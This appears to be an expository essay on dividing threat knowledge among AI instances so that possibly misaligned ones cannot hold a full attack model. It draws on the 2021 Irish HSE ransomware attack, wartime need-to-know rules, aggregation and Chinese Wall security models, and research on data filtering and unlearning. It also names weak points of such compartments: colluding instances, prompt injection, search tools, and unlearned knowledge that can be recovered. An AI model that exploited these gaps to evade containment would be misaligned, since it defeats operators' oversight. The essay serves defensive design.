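# Compartmentalizing threat knowledge across AI instances and tasks

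## What an attack model is and why an AI might be kept from holding one

Compartmentalization is the practice of dividing sensitive information among workers so that none has all of it. Armies and intelligence agencies developed it for people, and designers can also apply it to AIs that do defensive work, such as repairing software, screening orders for synthetic DNA and investigating break-ins to computer networks. This work uses *threat knowledge*, which is any information about how someone could attack a system or a population, from general techniques to particular weaknesses. An *attack model* is threat knowledge complete enough to describe a working attack from first step to final effect. A designer might divide a defensive job among several AIs so that none holds the attack model, hoping to use AIs that are less trustworthy than the whole job would require.

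### The attack model of a hospital network

Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE), which provides the country's public health services, lost most of its computer systems to criminals in May 2021. PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), a review that the HSE's board commissioned, traces the attack from beginning to end and is in effect an attack model written afterward.

On 16 March the attacker sent a phishing email, a message designed to trick its reader. Two days later an employee opened the attached Excel file, which infected one workstation. Over the next eight weeks the attacker took over accounts with administrator rights, broke into the HSE's servers and then into seven hospitals, and copied data out. *Lessons Learned from the HSE Cyber Attack* (2022), a briefing from the US health department (HHS), puts the amount copied at 700 gigabytes. At 1 a.m. on 14 May the attacker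 set off ransomware, a program that encrypts files so that their owner has to pay for the key.

The steps worked because of conditions inside the HSE. Its network was mostly flat, with few internal barriers. Nobody had mapped which administrators could reach which systems. The antivirus software on the first workstation had not updated its list of known threats for more than a year, and no team was monitoring alarms effectively. HSE managers reported that the ransomware had encrypted 80% of their systems. That morning 31 of the country's 54 acute hospitals cancelled some services, and recovery took over four months.

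Each part of this attack model suggests a job for a defender: filtering mail, watching administrator accounts, putting barriers into the network, and keeping backups offline. Many of these jobs require only part of the model. Someone updating antivirus software needs a list of machines and version dates, but not a plan of the hospital. Ranking the weaknesses is harder to divide up, because whoever decides which to fix first has to see how one leads to the next.

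PwC judged the attacker's techniques simple and well known. It said a more sophisticated attacker might have gathered intelligence in advance, and that the clinical harm could have been far worse if someone had targeted medical devices or destroyed data on a large scale. An AI securing the whole network would collect much the same intelligence. PwC recommends keeping an up-to-date register of equipment and a map of which critical operations depend on which technology. Defenders need that map to decide what to protect first, but an attacker could use it to choose targets.

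### The two places where an AI holds knowledge

An AI language model consists largely of *weights*, numbers set during training that hold the model's general knowledge, such as what a phishing email looks like and how ransomware tends to spread. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines weights as the learned parameters of a trained model. Every copy of the model has the same weights.

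An *instance* is one running copy of an AI, with its own task. Its *context* is the text it can see while it works: its instructions, the documents it has received, and the results of any tools it uses, such as a file search. An instance can normally get private facts about a hospital, such as which accounts can reach the radiology servers, only from its context. A *stateless instance* starts each task with an empty context and keeps nothing afterwards.

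A designer has far more control over context than over weights. The designer can keep a document out of an instance's context, but removing general knowledge from the weights requires altering the model itself. Dividing work among instances doesn't remove that knowledge, because they all share the same weights. Compartments can therefore restrict only what is in context. In the Irish case, they could have protected information about the conditions (the flat network, the unmapped permissions) but not about the techniques.

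Even the conditions can be kept only from an instance that cannot look for them itself. The attacker in Ireland does not seem to have arrived with a map of the network. It explored from inside, and the network's flat design let it move freely. An AI instance with broad access could do the same and fill its context with whatever the designer left out of its instructions.

### The argument for compartments

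The case for keeping an attack model away from an AI runs in five steps.

1. The first highly capable AIs may be imperfectly aligned, meaning that their aims may differ from the ones their developers intended, in ways that testing misses. This is a premise, and the later sections take it as given.
2. People will want these AIs to do defensive work. The sections on screening, software repair and intrusions look at three such jobs.
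3. A designer can divide much of that work so that no instance needs the attack model. The same three sections test this on real tasks, after the sections on which pieces must not meet and on how to write a brief.
4. An instance that lacks the attack model can do less harm if its aims are wrong or its user is malicious. This depends on what the model already knows, on whether instances forget and stay apart, and on whether the separation survives testing, and each of these has its own section.
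5. Such an instance might therefore need weaker assurances of alignment than an AI that holds everything. The section on who holds the joined picture tests how far this goes, since somebody may still have to see the whole.

Some security guidance already covers the possibility in the first step. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job*, a guide for corporate security chiefs, includes among its basic questions how far the damage would spread if an AI agent were misaligned. Recent attacks on healthcare providers make the demand in the second step easy to believe. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cookeville Medical Center Notifies Patients After July 2025 Ransomware Attack* (2026) cites the research firm Comparitech's count of 134 confirmed ransomware attacks on US healthcare providers in 2025. Hughes (2026) reported in *Cyberattack continues to disrupt operations at Signature Healthcare* that a Massachusetts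 hospital was diverting ambulances and using paper records after an attack that began on 6 April.

The less harm an AI instance could do, the weaker the assurances its operator needs about its behavior. Let *p* be the probability that an instance acts against the people it is supposed to serve, and *H* the harm it could then do. Expected harm is *p* × *H*, so an operator who will accept an expected harm of at most *T* needs *p* to be no larger than *T*/*H*. Alignment work lowers *p*, and compartments lower *H*. If an instance that sees only antivirus version dates could do a hundredth of the harm of one that sees the whole network, the operator could tolerate a *p* a hundred times larger. Anthropic's guide estimates harm more roughly, as scope multiplied by severity.

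This approach has two problems. First, the formula treats each instance separately, but instances of one model share their weights and so, probably, any flaw in their aims. Ten copies of a model may therefore be closer to one chance of disloyalty than to the ten that ten employees would present. If the copies can pass messages to each other, they can together do as much harm as one instance holding the complete attack model, however carefully the designer split it. Second, much harm requires no threat knowledge. An instance with permission to change hospital servers can wreck them without knowing how an outsider would break in. Limits on knowledge therefore have to be combined with limits on action, for which Anthropic advises granting the narrowest capability that still completes the task.

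### Three methods

Need-to-know is the rule that each worker receives only the information its own task requires. For an AI, this rule governs the *brief*, the instructions and facts that an instance gets at the start. A second method divides the task itself among different instances, and is related to the researcher Eric Drexler's proposal to spread AI work among many bounded services. A third method uses stateless instances, which keep no memory between tasks, to prevent an AI from gathering across many tasks information that it never received in a single one. This matters because individually harmless pieces of information can add up to a sensitive whole (the aggregation problem).

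*The Family of "Least X" Principles*, a set of design rules for AI systems with many components, takes nearly the same position. Under its principle of least context, even a smart component is safer if it has no information about what other components exist, how the overall system fits together or what the long-term goals are. Under its principle of least persistence, each component should keep as little as possible between calls. The rules allow exceptions, such as for a forecasting component, which does better with a record of its past accuracy.

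### Where need-to-know comes from

Need-to-know is a military and intelligence practice that spread widely during the Second World War. The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, had two basic rules: people had to need classified information for their jobs, and they could have only as much as their jobs required. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* also describes small teams that could not discuss or inspect each other's work, and factory blueprints that managers broke up so that no single reader learned much about the whole. In an agreement with Britain's codebreakers, the U.S. War Department (1943) restricted intelligence from decoded Axis messages to people who required it for their duties. After the war the practice developed into formal compartments with their own codewords and access procedures, and CIA (1977) dates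 the one for intercepted communications to 1946. The US government's current definition of need-to-know, which NIST's *need-to-know* entry reproduces, is a determination that someone requires specific classified information to perform an authorized governmental function. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, writing for the research organization RAND, now make compartmentalization the central principle for guarding AI companies' technical know-how, so that fewer people have complete knowledge. They are concerned with human staff and outside thieves, so applying the rule to the AIs themselves would extend their approach.

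The rule has two purposes. One is to limit what a disloyal worker can do. Trained scientists were scarce during the war, so the Manhattan Project's leaders knowingly hired people with doubtful clearances, weighing the risk each one posed against what he could contribute. This failed badly with Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who gave the Soviet Union a substantial part of the technical knowledge of the bomb. Fuchs worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the weapon, so dividing up factory blueprints elsewhere could do little to limit what he learned. Compartments would offer roughly the same trade-off with AI, where the counterpart of a disloyal worker is an instance with the wrong aims. A compartment can limit the damage such an instance does only if the instance works somewhere other than where the information is combined.

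The other purpose is to limit what a captured worker can reveal. Rules that the War Department adopted from the British warn that a single word from a prisoner of war could permanently deprive the codebreakers of their source on every front. Pilots acting on decoded intelligence were therefore to hear only details that were essential to the operation and could have come from elsewhere, such as air reconnaissance. A directive declassified by NSA, the US signals-intelligence agency, covers people who know about current signals intelligence. It lists flights over enemy territory and duties behind enemy lines among the activities that are hazardous for them.

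An AI, like a human worker, can be perfectly loyal and still be captured. This happens when a malicious user talks it into revealing what it has read, or when an attacker hides instructions in a document it has to process. An instance that opens suspicious email attachments for a hospital encounters the adversary every day, much like the pilot, so its context should hold very little about the rest of the network. AIs may suit compartments better than people do in this respect, because a pilot cannot forget last week's briefing before take-off, whereas a stateless instance keeps nothing from earlier tasks that it could reveal. However, whoever is questioning the instance can still reach everything in its weights.

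Both kinds of protection cause problems when someone needs to combine the separated information. In 1941 a US agreement on intercepted communications named only nine recipients. Decoded Japanese messages did not regularly reach the commanders in Hawaii, and nobody combined them into a meaningful whole or compared them with other sources. The CIA study attributes much of the failure to foresee the attack on Pearl Harbor to this. The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that the United States could have had the bomb eighteen months earlier, but the "two two's were in a different compartment." Szilard was among the loudest critics of compartmentalization, and the figure is his own. The usual harm may be smaller. In the CIA's survey of 163 employees, 73% said that nobody had denied them codeword information, though interviews with people closer to the system turned up more problems.

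Pieces of information about an attack can also stay separate without any secrecy rule. In the days before the ransomware ran in Ireland, two hospitals noticed suspicious activity, and one passed its alerts to the HSE's central IT office, but no central investigation followed.

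## Deciding which pieces of knowledge must not meet

Somebody should have connected the alerts at the two Irish hospitals. A designer of compartments has the opposite task of keeping pieces of knowledge apart. Before briefing any instance, the designer has to identify which pieces are harmless separately but dangerous together. Researchers who designed databases for classified information worked on much the same problem from the 1970s onward. They solved part of it and concluded that the rest has no general solution.

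### Aggregation and inference

Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues distinguish two problems in *NCSC Technical Report*, which the US National Computer Security Center issued in 1996. *Aggregation* is the problem of protecting a collection that is more sensitive than any single item in it. *Inference* is the problem of users deducing something secret from information they are allowed to see. The two are connected because most rules against large collections exist to prevent an inference.

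The traditional example is an intelligence agency's telephone book. Each entry is unclassified, but the complete book is classified, perhaps because it shows how many people work in each office. An example closer to an attack model is a communications network's list of failed circuits. Knowing about one or two failures is of little use to an attacker, but the full list may show that the whole network temporarily depends on a single link. Treating each outage report as secret would make the network impractical to run, so the operator protects only the full list.

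In both examples the items are all of one kind, and the danger comes from how many there are. Ashby and colleagues call this cardinal aggregation, and they knew of no general technique for dealing with it. The danger can also lie in the link between two different items. A list of employees and a list of salaries may both be harmless until somebody matches them up. A fairly simple remedy for this second kind, data association, is to store the links in a separate table and restrict access to it.

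The parts of an attack route are dangerous mostly because they can be linked. "An outsider can take over the web server" and "the web server can write to the file server" form a route because both mention the web server. A designer could give that server a different code name in each compartment and keep the list of code names elsewhere. Code names would give much less protection to a list of every unpatched machine in a hospital, because the list helps an attacker by being complete.

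Putting a label such as "unclassified" or "secret" on each item doesn't protect against either kind of combination. A label-based system compares each item's label with the reader's clearance, and normally treats a collection as no more sensitive than the most sensitive item in it. In aggregation, by definition, the collection is more sensitive than that. Someone who copies out the telephone book one entry at a time passes every check without any security mechanism failing. Ashby and colleagues point out that a database built to the highest security grade of the time was no better at preventing this than one built to a lower grade. Labelling every entry at the level of the whole book would prevent it, but then looking up a single phone number would require clearance for the whole book.

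Inference is harder still. Under the definition in *Secure Databases* (1979), security fails when what a user is not permitted to know overlaps with what the user does know, whether from earlier queries or from somewhere else. An operator can list what the database has released to a user, but not what the user already knew or will work out, so Ashby and colleagues accept that there is no general solution. For an AI instance, the outside knowledge includes whatever is in the weights, which the next section examines.

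### The US rule on compilations

*Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) allows American officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals an additional association or relationship. That relationship must meet the ordinary standards for classification, and the individual items must not already reveal it. The order is still in force, and *ISOO Notice 2026-01* (Information Security Oversight Office, 2026) applies it to classified information on AI systems.

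The Department of Defense's *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025) requires an authorized official to name the sensitive combinations of information in a written guide, specifically enough for other people to apply it. Officials can't classify information just because a lot of it is in one place; the combination has to reveal something new. The manual also has officials ask whether a capability is susceptible to data aggregation by AI.

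A designer of compartments could write a similar guide, with entries such as "no instance may see both the backup passwords and the map of the radiology network." But whoever writes it needs to understand how an attack would run, and so already holds much of the attack model.

Some specialists think it is a mistake to classify a collection of unclassified items. *Classification of Compilations of Information*, a chapter first published as an article in 1992, argues that this protects nothing, because an adversary can collect the items as easily as anyone else. If the whole is secret, at least one key piece has to be secret too. This is sometimes called the keystone principle, and it is a rule at the US Department of Energy. The chapter also objects that thresholds are arbitrary. If the location of one missile silo is unclassified but the locations of all 500 are classified, it is unclear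 whether to classify a list of 23, 498 or 499.

In a 1982 court case, a reporter sought the readiness ratings of the US Army's 168 major combat units. An Army regulation at the time described the ratings of any single unit as unclassified. The trial court ordered the Army to release them all, reasoning that different people could ask for one unit each. An appeals court reversed the decision, but by then the Army had rewritten its regulation to classify each unit's ratings. Applying the keystone principle would have led to roughly the same change, though it might have meant classifying the ratings of fewer units.

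The objection is weaker for AI instances than for foreign governments, because it depends on the adversary being able to collect every piece, and an instance with a short brief and no search tools can't. It applies in full once an instance has broad access to files or the network. The chapter's other advice is to assume that whoever receives a piece is an expert who has read everything already published on the subject. This carries over directly, since that description fits a large language model reasonably well.

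### The Chinese Wall

If labels can't determine which pieces of knowledge must be kept apart, the alternative is to base each access decision on what the reader has already seen. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) gives a mathematical form to a rule of this type from the financial industry. A market analyst with inside information about one oil company may not see inside information about a competitor, but may still advise a bank.

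In the model, the files about one company form a dataset, and the datasets of competing companies form a *conflict of interest class*. A new user may open any dataset. After that, the user may open only files in datasets they have already used or in conflict classes they haven't used yet. Two analysts of equal rank can therefore have different permissions only because they began with different oil companies.

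The system must record who has read what. In Brewer and Nash's example, an analyst falls ill and management wants a colleague to take over one of the analyst's datasets. Management can't tell from labels and clearances whether this is allowed, because that depends on what the colleague has already read.

Their model also gives the smallest number of people who can cover every company, which is the number of companies in the largest conflict class. More people may be needed if analysts choose freely which companies to follow. For example, if five analysts each follow a different car maker but all pick the same oil company, none of them can read the files of its competitor.

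Controlling what people read is not enough, either. An analyst who knows Oil Company A might copy some of its information into a bank's files, where a colleague who works for Oil Company B can read it. Brewer and Nash therefore restrict writing as well: users may write to one company's dataset only if they cannot read undisguised information from another's. AI instances that share a notebook or a code repository could leak in the same way. (Brewer and Nash's original proof has a major flaw, according to *Chinese Wall Security Policy Model*, a later chapter that generalizes the policy.)

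Strictly speaking, as Ashby and colleagues note, the Chinese Wall doesn't address aggregation, since two oil companies' secrets are no more secret when combined. But aggregation calls for the same method. Full protection would require the system to track everything a user has seen and decide each new request on that basis, which Ashby and colleagues say seemed insurmountable. This should be considerably easier with AI, because everything an instance sees during a task is text that its operator can log.

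### A network with two attack routes

Suppose that a small hospital network has five weaknesses, each of which lets an attacker take one step:

1. from the internet to the web server
2. from the web server to the file server
3. from the file server to the backups
4. from the web server to an administrator's workstation
5. from the workstation to the backups

An attacker who wants to destroy the backups has two routes, 1-2-3 and 1-4-5. The designer wants AI instances to examine the weaknesses without any instance learning either route.

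With two compartments, some instance must hold at least two of a route's three steps. Three compartments can limit every instance to one step, or a third, of either route. Step 1 is on both routes, so it must be alone. Steps 2 and 4 are on different routes and can share a compartment, as can steps 3 and 5. This gives the division {1}, {2,4} and {3,5}.

This is close to a Chinese Wall in which each route is a conflict class with three members, so the smallest possible number of instances is also three. But Brewer and Nash put each dataset in exactly one class, and step 1 belongs to both routes. A designer would instead have to record which pairs of steps conflict.

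Splitting the steps among three instances prevents any of them from identifying the one repair that would block both routes. That repair is weakness 1, and repairing any other single weakness leaves a route open. The instance with step 1 sees an exposed web server, but not what lies beyond it. The instance with steps 2 and 4 sees two ways out of the web server, and the one with steps 3 and 5 sees two ways into the backups. Either of these two might sensibly recommend repairing both of its weaknesses. That would block both routes, but it would take two repairs instead of one, and the instance couldn't tell that they were enough. If the hospital had time for only one repair this week and chose at random, it would have a one in five chance of picking the right one.

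| Division of the steps | Largest share of a route that one instance holds | Can an instance see why weakness 1 should come first? |
|---|---|---|
| {1,2,3,4,5} | all | yes |
| {1}, {2,3,4,5} | two thirds | no |
| {1,2,4}, {3,5} | two thirds | largely |
| {1}, {2,4}, {3,5} | one third | no |

The two middle divisions have the same largest share but are very different. An instance with steps 1, 2 and 4 can see that both ways onward from the web server depend on step 1, so it can recommend fixing that first without any information about the backups. An instance with steps 2, 3, 4 and 5 has everything except the way in, so it can't spot weakness 1. It is probably also more dangerous, because the one step it lacks is easy to guess.

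Every route in this network uses step 1, so withholding it leaves every other instance without a complete route, and repairing it leaves the attacker without one. In general, if withholding a set of steps breaks every route, repairing those steps will too. The pieces most worth hiding from an untrusted defender are therefore often the ones a defender most needs to see. The section on investigating intrusions discusses whether a program could find step 1 while the instances stay separate.

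### Measuring what an instance learns

Some steps are easier to guess than others, so counting steps can understate what an instance knows. An instance that knows steps 2 and 4 can probably guess step 1, because web servers usually face the internet. By count it holds a third of each route, but in practice it holds closer to two thirds.

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, proposed a measure that accounts for such guesses. They designed it for cases where a person tries to learn something harmful from an AI's answers. One can apply it to compartments by treating the instance as the person and its brief as the answers.

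Take a question that the instance should not be able to answer, such as which route leads to the backups. Let *p*₀ be the probability that the instance gives to the correct answer before reading its brief, and *p*₁ the probability afterwards. The *impermissible information leakage* is

IIL = *p*₁ × log(*p*₁ / *p*₀)

The logarithm measures how much the brief has multiplied the instance's confidence. The factor *p*₁ gives more weight to beliefs that end up strong. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% and a rise from 10% to 90% are both ninefold, so the logarithm alone would count them equally. Once it is multiplied by *p*₁, the leakage is about 0.02 in the first case and 1.98 in the second, using natural logarithms.

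A designer could set a limit on expected leakage and reject any arrangement that exceeds it. Glukhov and colleagues prove that such a limit also restricts how useful the system can be. They start with a simple mechanism that sometimes returns the AI's real answer and otherwise returns nothing. If the worst request would leak 2 units on average and the limit is 0.5, the mechanism may return the real answer only a quarter of the time, so honest users get a quarter of the value.

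Their more general result covers every mechanism that keeps to the limit. For an honest user who wants to learn something, the information gained can be no greater than the sum of three quantities:

- the leakage limit itself
- the part of the honest question that would still be open to someone who held the adversary's beliefs about the forbidden one
- whatever the exchange reveals about harmless answers to the forbidden question

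The bound uses whichever forbidden question and adversary make this sum smallest.

How much this restricts useful work depends on the job. Knowing the attack routes tells you very little about which antivirus programs are out of date, so for the job of finding those programs, the second quantity is large and even a tight limit leaves plenty of room. But when the job is choosing the first repair, anyone who knows both routes can see at once that step 1 is on both, so the second quantity is close to zero and a tight limit leaves little room.

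The restriction applies mainly to whoever ranks the weaknesses. An instance that only makes the repair can be told "fix weakness 1". That instruction picks one item out of five, so it conveys at most about 2.3 bits. The instance may guess that weakness 1 is important, but it doesn't learn where the routes go.

### When to stop dividing

A designer needs a rule for deciding whether the pieces are separated enough. The least demanding rule is that no instance may hold a complete route. This rule is easy to check, and two compartments are enough to satisfy it in the hospital network. But it permits the division {1}, {2,3,4,5}, in which one instance lacks only a step that it can guess. The missile-silo example has the same problem, because a list of 499 silos is incomplete but still reveals nearly all the locations.

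A stricter rule caps the share of the pieces that any one party can hold. Ashby and colleagues describe a version for databases. If 1,000 records become sensitive once someone has more than 300 of them, the operator can divide them into ten blocks of 100 and let each user see three blocks, but some users will have a legitimate need for a record in a fourth. For attack routes, if each instance may hold at most *m* of a route's *n* steps, the designer needs at least *n*/*m* compartments, rounded up.

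A maximum share ignores how easy each step is to guess, and it also works badly for short routes. Suppose a sixth weakness led straight from the web server to the backups. The route 1-6 would have only two steps, so an instance that saw either one would hold half the route. Under a limit of one third, no instance could look at either weakness. Short routes are presumably the ones attackers like best and defenders most need to examine.

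Both rules also require a list of the routes. A designer without one could bar instances from seeing two consecutive steps, which a simple program can enforce by comparing machine names. In the original network this takes only two compartments, {1,3,5} and {2,4}. The instance with steps 1, 3 and 5 then holds two thirds of each route, although it has to guess what connects the steps.

A limit on leakage accounts for guessable steps and short routes because it measures what the instance can work out, rather than counting what it received. But whoever measures the leakage, whether a person or a program, has to know the correct answer and so holds the combined knowledge. Leakage through an undiscovered route can't be measured, because nobody can write a question to test it. Leakage also measures only what the instance gains, so it can be small even when the instance ends up knowing the whole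 answer. For example, an instance that goes from 90% confidence to certainty has a leakage of only 0.11. The limit should therefore be paired with a ceiling on *p*₁.

All of these rules assume that the instances cannot pass each other what they know.

I expect a maximum share to be the most practical starting point where the routes are known, followed by a leakage test to catch the steps that an instance can infer. The test has to start before the instance is briefed, because the formula needs *p*₀, the probability that the model assigns to the right answer before it has been told anything.

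## Finding out what a model knows before it is told anything

Copies of a model share their weights, so they all start with the same *p*₀, however the designer divides the job. To give the instances different general knowledge, the designer has to change the weights or use different models.

### Case facts and techniques

A brief can withhold facts about one case, such as whether a particular hospital's web server can write to its file server, but not general techniques, such as how to turn that write access into control of the machine, because techniques appear in textbooks and public incident reports, which end up in training data.

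If a private fact becomes public, later models may learn it in training. PwC published its account of the Irish attack in 2021, so a current model may be able to describe the whole attack, including the flat network, without a brief. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives a knowledge cutoff of May 2026. That model might know about a software flaw that researchers published in April, but it could learn about one they found in August only from its context.

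| Defensive job | What a brief can withhold | What the weights probably supply |
|---|---|---|
| Updating antivirus software | the plan of the network | how malware gets past old versions |
| Repairing a known software flaw | which organizations run the program | how attackers exploit flaws of that type |
| Investigating a break-in | records from other machines | the usual order of an attacker's steps |
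| Screening DNA orders | the list of forbidden sequences, the customer's other orders | the published biology of dangerous pathogens |

Briefs protect most when an attack depends on details specific to one target, such as a hospital network. They probably protect least in biology, because a pathogen has the same properties everywhere and much of the research on it is public. Changing the model's weights would therefore help most with DNA screening.

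### Leaving a subject out of the training data

The most direct way to keep a technique out of a model's weights is to remove it from the training text. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained several models, each with 6.9 billion weights, after filtering out text related to biological threats. The stricter filter discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the main training text. A looser version used a small classifier to keep some of these documents in the last phase of training. On the harder of two question formats, the filtered models scored no better than chance on biothreat knowledge, and their performance on unrelated subjects did not measurably drop.

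Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered training data by individual tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads, so they could cut one passage out of an otherwise harmless article. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and biology as the neighboring subject worth keeping. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in biology.

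Both teams also tested whether fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of text, could restore the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues' models still resisted after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of biothreat text, whereas several hundred steps or fewer had undone earlier safeguards. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with training steps that worsen a model's predictions of medical text. Bringing their one-billion-parameter model up to the level of an unfiltered one then took over 20 times as much medical text as it did after filtering alone.

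This resistance is weaker than it sounds. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one run of O'Brien and colleagues' attack costs about $50 in computer time. But the price matters mainly to developers who publish their weights. An instance in a compartment normally can't retrain itself, so the designer cares more about how the model performs as it stands. Designers can still use retraining as an imperfect test of whether knowledge is missing or only hidden. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) shows that altering some of a model's weights, without changing its outputs, can reverse which of two models is slower to retrain.

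### Confining a subject to removable weights

Filtering produces one model that lacks knowledge of a subject, but a designer may want some instances to have that knowledge. The alternative is to train the model to store it in a part of the network that the operator can remove.

During training, each example produces a gradient, a set of small changes to the weights that would improve the model's prediction. Cloud and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, block some of these changes, so that chosen examples alter only a chosen region of the network. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, refined the method and tried to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia:

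1. They reserved some of the weights for biology, and let articles labeled as biology change only those.
2. On articles that were clearly about something else, they switched the reserved weights off, so that the model learned to work without them.
3. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

This slowed the learning of general knowledge by 6%. Restoring the biology took 92 million tokens of fine-tuning, about the same as after filtering. The method's main advantage over filtering is that it tolerates labeling mistakes. Once a region has specialized in biology, unlabeled biology articles mostly change that region too.

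In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) come closest to giving each compartment its own weights. They added four small modules to an 800-million-parameter model, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. An operator can switch each module on or off, so one training run gives 16 combinations. A DNA-screening instance could have virology without cybersecurity, and an instance repairing software could have the reverse. The results roughly matched those of five separately filtered models, with a fifth of the training compute.

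A model retains some knowledge of a subject after the module for it is switched off. In a test where half the training data had no labels, the model with a module switched off predicted text on the missing subject about as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. A model trained on filtered data did about as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through. Roland and colleagues found that removal became more effective as models grew, up to 5 billion parameters, the largest size they tried. They have not tested it at the scale of leading models.

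Both of these methods have to start before training. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) adapted the idea to mixture-of-experts models that had already been trained. In these models, a router sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks, called experts. The researchers added new experts, trained the router to send hazardous text to them, and then deleted them. They also used a light round of unlearning to reduce the hazardous knowledge that remained elsewhere in the model. On WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons on which guessing scores 25%, Qwen3.5 scored 80.8% with the new experts and 32.4% without them.

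All of these experiments remove whole subjects. The five steps of the hospital attack all belong to cybersecurity, so a designer could not give one instance the technique for step 2 and another the technique for step 3 without labeling training data finely enough to separate the two. Roland and colleagues also accept that a clean separation may be impossible where a dangerous capability overlaps heavily with a useful one.

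### Unlearning after training

Unlearning adjusts the weights of a finished model until it performs badly on a chosen subject. RMU, a widely used method, trains the model so that hazardous text pushes its internal activity in a random direction, while harmless text produces nearly the same activity as before. This takes much less compute than training a new model, but the knowledge usually stays in the weights. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy after every method they tested, provided that unlearning had left the model's other abilities largely intact.

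Jin and colleagues' comparison is more informative, because they didn't set out to restore the knowledge. They fine-tuned their models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, after removing the life-science material. The score of a Qwen3.5 model that had unlearned biology with RMU rose from 44.1% to 78.3%, close to the original 83.2%, so most of the knowledge was probably in the weights all along. The score of the version with deleted experts rose only from 32.4% to 42.8%. Deletion worked less well on another model, Intern-S2, whose score rose from 29.6% to 55.0%.

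A model can sometimes recover an unlearned fact without retraining. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) note in *Making LLMs Truly Forget* that a model can often reconstruct the fact by reasoning from related facts it still has. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) found that putting more emphasis on the keywords in a question could revive the knowledge, and that unlearning methods strong enough to prevent this tended to damage the model generally. According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), nobody can currently certify that unlearning has removed knowledge from a deployed model rather than concealed it. Designers should probably assume that an instance still has any knowledge its model was trained to unlearn.

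### Using different models

A designer could also put a different company's model in each compartment. This would help if the models had different gaps in their knowledge or different flaws in their goals. Research on forecasting and estimation suggests that these models are more alike than their separate origins would imply.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean that they always erred together. One likely reason is that all three companies train on much of the same public internet. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had small models estimate quantities. The errors in two answers from the same model correlated at 0.906, and in answers from different models at 0.591. For *n* answers with an average correlation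 *r*, the number of independent answers they are worth is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Thirty answers from different models are therefore worth about 1.65 independent ones, and thirty from one model about 1.1.

Choosing models from different developers may help a little. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer make more similar errors, although the study of small models could not detect such a difference between families. It also found that more accurate models make more similar errors, which is a problem for a designer who wants capable models. These studies give some reason to doubt that a second company's model would lack techniques that the first one has. They did not measure the models' aims, so they don't show whether the two would be disloyal together.

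### How missing knowledge can return

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their filtered models could use facts they had never learned. They had another AI write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. In the closed-book version the model saw only the question, and in the open-book version it also saw the abstract. The filtered models did well on the open-book version. Adding a safeguard that disrupts a model's processing of hazardous text prevented this, but no combination of safeguards worked when the model was both fine-tuned and shown the abstract.

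This is a weakness for a developer who publishes weights, but it is closer to the intended result for a designer of compartments, because after filtering, a brief can supply or withhold the technique. However, an instance with a search tool can undo the filtering by looking the technique up.

Models can also infer facts that no single document states. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes an early experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model on statements that a fictional chatbot called Pangolin speaks German. When they later prompted the model as Pangolin, it answered in German. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model on the distances between an unnamed city and known cities. The model could then name the city as Paris, although no single distance was enough to identify it. In later tests, models fine-tuned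 on risky choices could describe themselves as risky, and *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) found that a model can use facts from earlier training to interpret examples of behavior it sees later.

A filter therefore has to catch hints as well as instructions, and no blocklist is likely to contain them all. The same ability puts case facts at risk, because if an operator fine-tunes a model on records from several compartments, the model may learn connections that the compartments were meant to prevent.

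General ability can also make up for a lack of specific training. Anthropic did not train Opus 5 specifically for cybersecurity, but the model's skill at finding software flaws still improved. Quartz (2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests, Opus 5 found vulnerabilities 79.4% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5, then the company's strongest cybersecurity model. Opus 5 was much worse at exploiting them, producing 4 working exploits to Mythos 5's 13.

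### The cost to defenders

A defender needs much of the same knowledge as an attacker. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts* (2026) points out that checking patches and detecting intrusions require the same basic knowledge as automated attacks on unknown flaws, and that vaccine modeling overlaps with work on making viruses more transmissible. Overall test scores can hide what defenders lose when this knowledge is removed from a model, because most of the questions are about other subjects.

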